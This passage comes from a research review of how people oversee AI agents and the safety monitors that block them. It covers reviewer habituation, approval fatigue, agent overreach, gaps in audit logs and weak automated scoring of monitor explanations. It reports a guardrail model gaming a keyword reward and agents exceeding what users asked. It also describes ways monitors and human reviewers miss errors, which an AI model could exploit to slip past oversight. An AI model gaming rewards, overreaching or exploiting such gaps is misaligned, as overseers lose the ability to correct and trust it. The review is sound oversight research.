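*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies whose subject is closer to AI safety monitors. Each study had twelve participants from a large technology company, who reviewed what a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI had done. The agent records its plan, actions and screenshots in a trace, with summaries in between.

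In the first study, participants used the agent as it was and often missed its mistakes. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made up an estimate, which only three participants noticed. Some participants said that when the agent asked them to approve an action, they wanted to propose an alternative instead of accepting or rejecting it. Reviewers of blocks may want the same, so the experiment on monitors should let even the group that sees only the verdict write their own revisions.

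The second study compared three summaries of the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text described the answer with links to evidence, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. However, each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Perhaps more usefully, participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A monitor's explanation could have the same effect if it describes a careful sequence of checks that happened to miss the approval.

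For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, linked each requirement to the evidence for it, and compared this version with the ordinary trace. With each version, each participant judged two right answers and two wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgments. The average confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each type of judgment implies that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version, and that the two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers.

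Participants did catch wrong answers faster with the new version, taking 230 seconds on average compared with 271 before. But when they missed one, their confidence in their judgment was higher than with the old version, rising from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With only 24 wrong answers for each version, the study could reliably have detected only a very large improvement in error-finding, of about 35 percentage points. The rise in confidence is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to very large.

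The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. A monitor's message has the same weakness if it presents "approval: none found" as a settled fact. It would be better to state which messages the monitor searched, so that a user who approved the deletion by phone could see why the monitor missed the approval.

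Participants in these studies looked for an agent's mistakes in finished work, with a trace that supported the agent's answer. Someone reviewing a monitor's block looks for the monitor's mistakes, and the monitor's text gives reasons against the agent's proposed action. The reviewer also has less to read, usually one command and a short message. Both differences could make mistakes easier to find, but nobody has tested this.

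In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people miss mistakes by having 36 participants each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. Although participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

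Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its code. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. An ordinary example wouldn't reveal this defect, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

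The closest parallel is with suggested revisions, because a revision that has already passed the monitor resembles code that has passed the automatic checks. A reviewer might see that the revision freed enough space and never try to restore a file. Asking the monitor whether its own revision is safe would be another generic check. A monitor could help by naming the one test that would reveal a problem, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not try anything like this, and none of their participants received an explanation from a monitor.

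A block could also make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If this difference isn't due to chance, a reviewer who has just seen a dangerous command might check the accompanying revision more carefully. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Results also varied with programming skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so a study that recruits only engineers could overstate how well ordinary users of coding agents would do.

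### Evidence without the argument

The closest published design to the missing experiment is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The researchers asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. For each sentence, a second AI system had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and given a judgment with a confidence level. The researchers split the raters into ten groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group got no help, eight saw different parts of the system's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite conclusions.

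They focused on 280 sentences that the system was unsure about. The system judged 60.5% of these correctly, and raters without help judged 69.3% correctly. Raters who saw just the search results and the selected quotations, without the system's reasoning or judgment, reached 73.3%. No other form of help significantly improved on the accuracy of raters without help.

Splitting the results by whether the system was right shows why. When it was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, which is not a significant difference. Reasoning and judgments together raised accuracy more, to 86%, when the system was right. But when it was wrong, they made raters significantly less accurate than raters with no help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed,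 possibly because people ignored them.

This measure of overreliance is stricter than counting how often people agree with a wrong judgment. Some raters would have made the same mistake on their own, so Jain and colleagues attribute only the additional mistakes to the system. To measure overreliance this way, a study of monitors needs the group that sees no verdict.

For the backups, the quotations correspond to the user's request, the chat messages that mention the directory, and the list of other copies. The results suggest showing these before the monitor's conclusion, or even instead of its argument. But the most successful group never learned what the system had concluded, while a reviewer of a blocked action always knows, because the action didn't run. In uncertain cases, a company could avoid this problem by pausing the action and asking the reviewer to decide, without calling it a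 block. The quotations would also miss an approval given by phone.

The same help stopped working in a later round, when raters from the same pool had become better at the task. Those without help now got 82.7% of the full set of sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with judgments and confidence made people less accurate than no help. A message that helps new reviewers may therefore harm experienced ones, and a single session with volunteers could easily mislead a company about its own analysts.

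Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. The questions covered a much wider range, from general knowledge to spotting deception. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people could have done about as well by copying its answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

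Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, which seems a little strong. The suggestions didn't help when the model was wrong and people most needed help, but by the stricter measure people did no worse on average than they did without them. Participants' behaviour does give some support to the overreliance reading. They tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct, and they used the suggestions as a shortcut on tedious questions. The experiment had no group that saw the answers without the explanations, so it can't show what the explanations contributed.

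If a monitor offered two revisions, such as clearing the build cache and moving the backups, reviewers might likewise settle on the first. Randomizing the order would show whether they do. The comparison with blocks is otherwise fairly loose, because most of the questions were unrelated to safety and the participants were not experts. One exception is SHADE-Arena, a set of tests about sabotage by AI agents. On these tests, the majority answer of people without help was right 42.2% of the time, and the model's answer was right 57.8% of the time. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations.

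People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions, so any explanation could help only a little by encouraging people to override the model. For unwarranted blocks, explanations could probably help users more than analysts this way, because users know what they approved.

Whether people check an explanation also depends on how much work checking takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports experiments in which online workers relied less on wrong predictions when the explanation was simpler than the task, and when a correct answer earned them more money. A link to the one chat message that the monitor took as a refusal would simplify checking, because reading that message is much easier than searching the whole conversation. The financial incentive is harder to reproduce in a study with volunteers, but researchers could at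 least pay a bonus for each correct decision, and a larger one for cases where a mistake would be serious.

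## How judgement changes over many blocked actions

An explanation that helps volunteers in a one-hour experiment may not help an analyst in their third month of using the monitor. A volunteer who judges 16 blocks in one sitting is fresh and has no history with the monitor. The analyst has read hundreds of similar messages, has an opinion about how often the monitor is wrong, and may have other cases waiting, all of which can affect how they use an explanation.

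### Fifteen days of security warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. The best evidence on how it affects responses to security messages comes from *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). Each weekday for three weeks, students used their own phones to download and rank three apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four of the possible permissions were dangerous, such as deleting the user's photos or charging their credit card. Participants had to pass a quiz on these four before they started, and they were told they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

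The study measured adherence, meaning whether a participant rejected an app when the warning listed a dangerous permission. The 102 participants each saw about five warnings per weekday, and 2,695 of the 7,248 warnings listed a dangerous permission. Adherence fell substantially over the three weeks, but much more slowly in a randomly chosen group whose warnings kept changing in appearance. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a press release about the study, changes like these led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time.

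The difference between the two groups probably comes from attention. Participants had all passed the quiz, so they can't have ignored the warnings out of ignorance. They may have learned that the warnings were empty, because the apps were safe and installing them did no harm, but that lesson was the same in both groups. In a separate laboratory experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked at repeated warnings less and less over five days, with a partial recovery overnight. A study that lasts one afternoon would miss the recovery and most of the decline.

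The result doesn't transfer directly to blocks. With a permission warning, people decide whether to go ahead, and clicking through is easy. With a block, the action has already stopped. A tired reviewer may leave it stopped because that takes no effort, or may approve it if the interface presents the block as one more prompt to clear. Habituation could make people uphold more unwarranted blocks or override more warranted ones, so a study has to track both over time. Vance and colleagues could also treat higher adherence as better because every dangerous permission should have been rejected. Some blocks are unwarranted, and a more eye-catching message about one of those might just lead more people to uphold it.

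Most users may see too few blocks to get tired of them. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer include a denial by the monitor. But *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even if people can consciously tell the two apart. A user could therefore skim the first block message they see because it looks like an ordinary notification. The same research found that making warnings look different from notifications, or making people respond to them differently, reduces this carryover.

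### When most blocks are mistakes

People also learn from experience how far to trust a monitor, and they can be right to trust it less. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that its monitor blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of a small set of dangerous ones. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the monitor would block about 8 of those and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be unwarranted. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, only about a third of the blocks would be unwarranted.

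A user in the first situation who starts overriding almost every block is responding sensibly to what they have seen, and a good explanation has to persuade them to accept a warranted block despite that habit. An experiment with equal numbers of warranted and unwarranted blocks wouldn't produce the habit, so at least some participants should see the mix that occurs in real use.

Reviewers can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. If they override a block and the action proves harmless, they learn that the monitor was wrong. They usually can't find out whether a block they upheld was right, because the action never runs. A reviewer who upholds every block could therefore work with a poor monitor for a year and still think well of it.

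### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Some developers publish data on how people respond to permission prompts, which is the closest thing to a public record of many repeated decisions. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of prompts, then reported 97% in August 2026. These prompts are for ordinary actions that no monitor has blocked. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently push back on some requests.

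A careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If only one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was evaluating. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

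The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A study with only a few prompts per person would have made human review look more than three times as effective as it was later in a session. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous commands appeared at random points, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

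The testers also caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor allowed. But Anthropic sells the monitor and published these results to explain why it was making the monitor the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk. And they saw an ordinary prompt with no warning, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when a monitor blocks an action and gives a reason.

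Developers now commonly worry about approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity and Anthropic call it a core weakness of asking people about every action, and that Microsoft wants to send people only high-impact or uncertain actions. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind predicts that attackers will deliberately cause approval fatigue or show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

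### Eighteen actions under three permission designs

If people tire of prompts, it seems sensible to let them set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of these. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

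One group approved or denied every action. In another, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and passing ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Before the day began, the last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

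| | Approve each action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Users saw fewer prompts with the rules, but any reduction in total time could be due to chance.

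Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did.

Part of that difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But this can't explain all of the difference. For reading private messages, 17 people approved the prompt and two had an "allow" rule, so the action ran for 19 of 35 people (54%). Among those who approved each action separately, it ran for 12 of 34 (35%). Yan's experiment can't show why people approved more under their own rules. Perhaps a prompt seems safer when it comes from a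 rule the user wrote.

Yan recruited the last participants only for the rules group, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar (25 points) among those recruited earlier. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Nearly all of them let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and a person can reasonably accept help they didn't ask for. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about fatigue.

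The experiment shows why studies of monitors need to measure which actions finally run. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, and the rules cut the number of prompts by 40% compared with approving every action. Someone who measured only those two things would have recommended the design that let through the most overreach. The experiment can't show what explanations do, because all three groups read the same descriptions of the actions.

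### What practitioners read and skip

People who use agents at work report similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter look mainly at the command or title. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the true rates of careless reading are probably higher.

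People pay more attention when an action looks risky. About three quarters of survey respondents check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. This is encouraging for monitors, because a blocked action is usually both risky and unexpected. Deadlines reduce attention. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." In the survey, 42.1% sometimes skip the agent's written reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. This is another reason for the backup message to open with the missing approval. The directory path belongs beside it, since it is one of the few things that many people check.

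More than half of the practitioners surveyed also asked for a lasting record of what the agent did, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. They also recommend letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. After one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A reviewer who upholds the block on the backups has the same problem, because they may mean that this command is wrong or that the agent should leave the backups alone altogether.

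*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but most of them rarely watched the agent while it worked, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. The researchers and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now.

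The developers took four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Passing tests are weak evidence, as the hidden defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues showed. The last shortcut is the most worrying for monitors, because reviewers who don't understand a command depend most on the monitor's explanation of it and are probably the least likely to question it.

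Developers also complained that each time an agent fixed something, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed other parts. A suggested revision creates the same work unless the message shows exactly how the revision differs from the blocked action. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that tools for comparing versions of code should also display the agent's intent and propose tests, though they haven't tried this.

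People can take shortcuts while still interacting with an agent, so counting interactions won't reveal who is doing it. Dissanayake and colleagues heard from people who kept approving actions and asking for fixes but paid attention only to whether the final result worked. Some didn't notice at the time that their attention had slipped, so asking them about it afterwards has limits too.

### What field logs leave out

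A company that runs a monitor can log what thousands of people do on real work over many months without recruiting anyone, which no experiment can match. But each log entry has more than one possible interpretation.

| Log entry | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The reviewer thought the block was wrong | They may have been in a hurry |
| Appeal | The user disputed the block | Users who give up or find a way around it leave no appeal |
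| Accepted revision | The revision was good enough to run | The reviewer may have missed a fault |
| Time before a decision | How long someone read | The message may have sat open unread |
| Later reversal | The first decision was a mistake | Most mistakes never come to light |

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) shows how hard review logs are to interpret. In its logs of people reviewing code written by AI agents, reviewers approved more of the code over time and wrote 28% fewer comments on particular lines. They may have learned that the code was good, had too much work, or stopped looking properly. The study favours the last explanation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. It argues that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agent would still have inspected its code as closely as before. That seems too strict, since it is reasonable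 to check a reliable source less, and the study accepts that some of the decline may have been rational. The time before a decision also rose over the same period, which the study attributes mostly to code waiting longer in the queue rather than to more careful reading.

The worst gap in the logs is that they don't show whether upheld blocks were correct. When a reviewer overrides a block, the action runs and its effects may show whether it was harmful, but an upheld block leaves no effects to check. Suppose that a monitor blocks 1,000 actions in a month, 800 of them correctly, and that reviewers override 20 of the correct blocks and 60 of the mistaken ones. If the company counts only the 60 harmless overrides as the monitor's mistakes, it will estimate the error rate at 6%. The true rate is 20%, because reviewers upheld another 140 mistaken blocks, which the log doesn't distinguish from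 the 780 correct blocks they upheld.

Now suppose the company adds explanations and the number of harmless overrides falls from 60 to 40. The company can't tell from the log whether the monitor made fewer mistakes that month or the explanations persuaded people to accept 20 more of its mistakes.

Comparisons between groups of users have a different problem, because people choose their own settings. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its monitor. The monitor may well explain the difference, but people who choose to approve every action themselves may also be doing riskier work. Logs also contain only the decisions that people still make. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either turned permission prompts off or clicked "don't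 ask again" for shell commands, so the logs don't show what they would have decided about those commands.

A program can accurately predict approvals in a user's records without learning anything about what the user wants. If 97% of the answers in a log are approvals, a program that always predicts "approve" is right 97% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn for the same reason against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which data an agent should be allowed to share in various imagined situations, and predicted their answers with 85.1% accuracy, but those answers came from a study that asked people to think about their preferences, not from approval records.

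### Audits, test blocks and staggered launches

The most direct remedy is to have experts check a random sample of blocks, including undisputed ones. In the example above, suppose they examine 200 of the 920 upheld blocks and find that 30 (15%) were unwarranted. The company can then estimate that reviewers upheld about 138 mistaken blocks. Since reviewers overrode another 60, they missed about 70% of the monitor's mistakes, or between 60% and 75% given the sample's margin of about five points.

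Like the raters in a study, the experts should judge each case before they see the monitor's explanation or the reviewer's decision. They should also ask the user within days about any approvals given outside the session, because few people will remember a phone call about old backups a month later.

A company could also plant a few test blocks with a known answer, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. For example, the monitor could occasionally block a harmless action that the user has just explicitly approved. If people override fewer of these blocks each month, they are relying on the monitor too much. Each test delays the user slightly, so the company should tell people in advance that it runs them, although knowing this may make them more alert.

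The company can measure how the effect of explanations changes over time by introducing them in stages. Suppose it has 40 teams and switches explanations on for ten randomly chosen teams at the start of weeks 1, 5, 9 and 13. In week 12, ten teams have had them for nearly three months, another ten for less than a month and ten not at all. The teams without explanations show which changes would have happened anyway, such as those caused by an update to the monitor. Comparing the group that has had explanations longest with the newest group shows whether the effect wears off. The company still has to audit a sample of blocks from every group, because otherwise it will only find out whether explanations change the number of overrides. From week 13 every team has explanations, so it may be worth leaving a few teams without them for longer as a comparison.

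Some remedies try to prevent the decline in attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, splitting long supervision into shifts and tracking how acceptance rates change as people tire. It also recommends that nobody supervise an agent if they benefit from its output being approved. For blocked actions, this rule would exclude the user, who wants the task finished but is often the only person who knows what they agreed to. A workable compromise might be to have the user state what they approved and an analyst make the decision.

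## Automated scores of the monitor's text

Experts need time to audit even 200 blocks, but a developer rewriting a monitor's prompt may want to compare twenty versions in a day, so developers often use a program to score the monitor's text. The program may count the words the text shares with a reference, compare lists of numbers that represent the two texts' meanings, or have a model judge grade the text. All three methods are fast enough to score every block, but each can give a high score to a message that would mislead a reviewer.

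### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE are the best-known overlap scores. Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries, and both compare a text with a reference written by a person or another model. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. For ROUGE, researchers usually report a kind of average of the share of the reference that appears in the text and the share of the text that appears in the reference. BLEU uses only the second share, for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, and it penalizes texts that are shorter than the reference.

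Suppose the reference explanation for the backups is "The deletion falls outside the request and the backups cannot be restored." The monitor writes the same sentence with "can" in place of "cannot". Eleven of the twelve words match, so ROUGE-1 is 92 out of 100. The changed word also breaks two of the eleven pairs, three of the ten triples and three of the nine runs of four, so BLEU is lower:

BLEU = (11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10 × 6/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.77

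The table compares this message with two others, with all scores out of 100.

| Monitor's message | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deletion falls outside the request and the backups can be restored. | 92 | 92 | 77 |
| Nobody asked for these files to go, and once gone they are lost for good. | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| If this afternoon's release fails, engineers will need these files to roll back. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

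The message with "can" scores far above the others, although it removes the main reason for the block. A reviewer who believes it may well let the deletion run. "Nobody asked for these files to go" gives both of the reference's reasons in other words and scores almost zero. The point about rolling back the release is a good reason to keep the backups, but it scores zero because the reference's writer didn't think of it. In a sixty-word message, changing only "cannot" to "can" would lower the score even less, leaving a ROUGE-1 of 98.

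Automated scores of suggested revisions have the same problem. If the reference is "clear the build cache", then "clear the build server" matches three words out of four, while "ask the user first" matches only one.

Developers can add more references, but they can't list every sound reason in advance. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), a study of explanations of software failures, therefore calls similarity to a reference a weak proxy. A correct explanation can use very different words from the reference, and a text that shares most of its words with the reference can still get the cause wrong.

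Porbeck and colleagues use two other automatic checks, which need no reference. An explanation passes the first if it refers to the code at least twice, for example by line number, whether or not those are the right lines. It passes the other if its Flesch-Kincaid grade, a rough estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, is 12 or lower:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

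The reference message about the backups gets a grade of 7.8. The false version gets 6.8, which counts as slightly more readable, because "can" has one syllable fewer. "Violates policy" gets 20.6 and fails because both of its words have three syllables, although it is not hard to read and should fail for a different reason.

### Comparing meanings as numbers

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

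cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the lists' geometric lengths, so only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the lists point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

This method should recognize "lost for good" as close to "cannot be restored". But it may also put "can be restored" close to "cannot be restored", because both are about restoring the same backups. The monitor's text still loses points for giving a sound reason that is missing from the reference.

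Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) compare these scores with a human reader's judgement in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. The paper studies LR-GUARD, a faster version of their guardrail ARBITER, which argues both sides before it decides. ARBITER takes 9.8 seconds per prompt, mostly to write out the arguments. LR-GUARD replaces the written arguments with 32 learned slots that the model processes in one pass, and it returns a verdict in about half a second. If someone wants the reasons, a separate component reconstructs them afterwards, which brings the total to 2.8 seconds. LR-GUARD checks users' prompts, but a monitor for agents could also write explanations only for the blocks that a person opens.

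Islam and colleagues compared the reconstructed reasons with what ARBITER had written about the same prompts. On the WildGuardMix dataset, the average ROUGE-L was between 60 and 65, depending on the training data, and the average cosine similarity was between 0.86 and 0.89. One annotator then read 100 reconstructions from this dataset. The case for "safe" kept its meaning in 89 of them, the case for "unsafe" in 95, and the final comparison in 84. All three parts kept their meaning in only 72. In 15 of the 100, the final comparison didn't match LR-GUARD's verdict.

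The annotator found that most individual parts kept their meaning in different words, so a ROUGE-L in the low sixties understates the text's quality. A similarity of almost 0.9 overstates it, because more than a quarter of the reconstructions had lost the meaning of at least one part, and neither average identifies which ones. The annotator's figure is also rough, with a margin of about nine points either way, and no other annotator checked it.

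These scores also count ARBITER's text as the right answer, so if ARBITER misread a prompt, LR-GUARD gets a high score for repeating the mistake. If the two guardrails reach different verdicts, a close copy of ARBITER's reasons will contradict LR-GUARD's verdict, which may explain some of those 15 cases.

### When a monitor learns to please the score

Weak scores do more damage when developers train a monitor to raise them. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, trained a model called GuardAdvisor to label users' prompts as harmful or harmless and give a short reason. It passes this advice to the main model rather than blocking harmful prompts.

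A reward for matching keywords was easy to cheat. It rose almost to its maximum within the first six training steps, although the explanations had not become consistent with the labels. In one example, the user asked for places in the UK that would sell alcohol without checking customers' ages. The output opened with the standard phrase for a harmless prompt, then explained at length why the request was harmful. The output still earned the keyword reward because it contained the right phrase.

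Huang and colleagues instead used a model judge for the reward. It compares GuardAdvisor's output with a reference explanation written by another language model. Both texts must contain exactly one label, and the labels must match. The explanations only have to share at least one substantive reason and not contradict each other, and minor omissions are allowed.

This stops the cheating in the alcohol example, but it's still a lenient test of an explanation. Suppose the monitor writes, "The deletion falls outside the request, and this directory holds the live customer database." The first reason matches the reference, so the explanation could easily pass even though its claim about the database is false.

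For the published accuracy figures, Huang and colleagues used a different and even less demanding judge prompt, which checks only whether the label is right and whether the explanation fits it. By this standard, GuardAdvisor was correct on 95.1% of harmless prompts and 86.0% of harmful ones. A monitor that blocked the deletion only "because this directory holds the live customer database" would also count as correct, because the verdict is right and the reason, if true, would justify it. The figures therefore mostly measure the accuracy of the verdicts. Two people checked 128 examples from the dataset and found only one problem between them, but they applied the same two checks.

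### What a model judge can see

A model judge usually receives the explanation, a list of criteria and some of the facts, and returns a grade. Unlike an overlap score, it can detect that the word "can" reverses the meaning of the sentence about the backups. It can also give credit for the point about rolling back the release, even if no reference includes it. However, it can check the explanation only against the facts in its prompt. If the user approved the deletion by phone, the judge is no more likely than an analyst to detect that the explanation is wrong.

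*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark that used a model to judge text about agents. It contains 569 records of agents at work. Each model under test read a record, described any risks and labelled the record safe or unsafe. For the unsafe records, GPT-4 compared the model's description with a human-written one and scored how well the model's description identified the risk.

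On 50 unsafe records, GPT-4's scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human annotators, where 1 is the maximum. This is a good result, but correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It would be 1 even if GPT-4 scored every description exactly 20 points higher than the annotators did.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4 scored only the descriptions of unsafe records. On records where an attacker might have hidden instructions in the data the agent reads, one small Llama 2 model's descriptions scored 87 out of 100, but the model recognized only 7.5% of the safe records as safe. A monitor like this would explain its correct blocks well but also block almost everything else, and its explanation score wouldn't show those wrong blocks.

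### Model judges compared with people

Porbeck and colleagues compared three model judges with human judges. GPT-5 mini wrote 24 explanations of why a program had failed a test, three for each of eight bugs. Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, read the explanations alongside a short description of the real cause and passed or failed each one on four criteria. The model judges graded the same explanations. The table shows their averages, and the last column shows how often a judge would have agreed with people if it had passed everything.

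| Criterion | People passed | Judges passed | Agreement | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Helps the reader act | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

On all four criteria, the model judges agreed with people little or no more than chance would predict, with a kappa between about 0 and 0.09. A program that passed every explanation without reading it would have agreed with people more often than the judges did, as the last column shows. This makes it hard to accept Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that model judges are a reliable substitute for people on everything except brevity. On brevity, the judges were clearly too generous, which matters because a monitor's readers may have only a minute.

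This sample contained hardly any bad explanations, so the judges may still be able to recognize them. The published vote shares imply that each of the 24 explanations got a pass from at least half of the participants on identifying the problem, on clarity and on helping the reader act. A better test would include explanations known to be bad. A monitor's developer could take 100 sound explanations, reverse one fact in a copy of each, and compare how many originals and copies the judge passes. If the judge passes 90% of both, it can't detect this kind of mistake.

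Running a judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. In all twelve of its runs, Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the three judges, gave every explanation a passing grade for helping the reader act. Those grades are consistent but don't help a developer choose between two explanations.

The best evidence for the judges comes from a later stage of the study, in which models tried to fix the bugs. Porbeck and colleagues gave each explanation a total score based on the four judged criteria and the two automatic checks. In the largest set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, explanations in the top quarter led to a successful fix 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the bottom quarter and 50% with no explanation. The two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The scores therefore seem somewhat informative, but some bugs may be easier both to explain and to fix. In each trial, the same model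 also wrote the explanation, graded it and attempted the fix, and people might not benefit from the same explanations.

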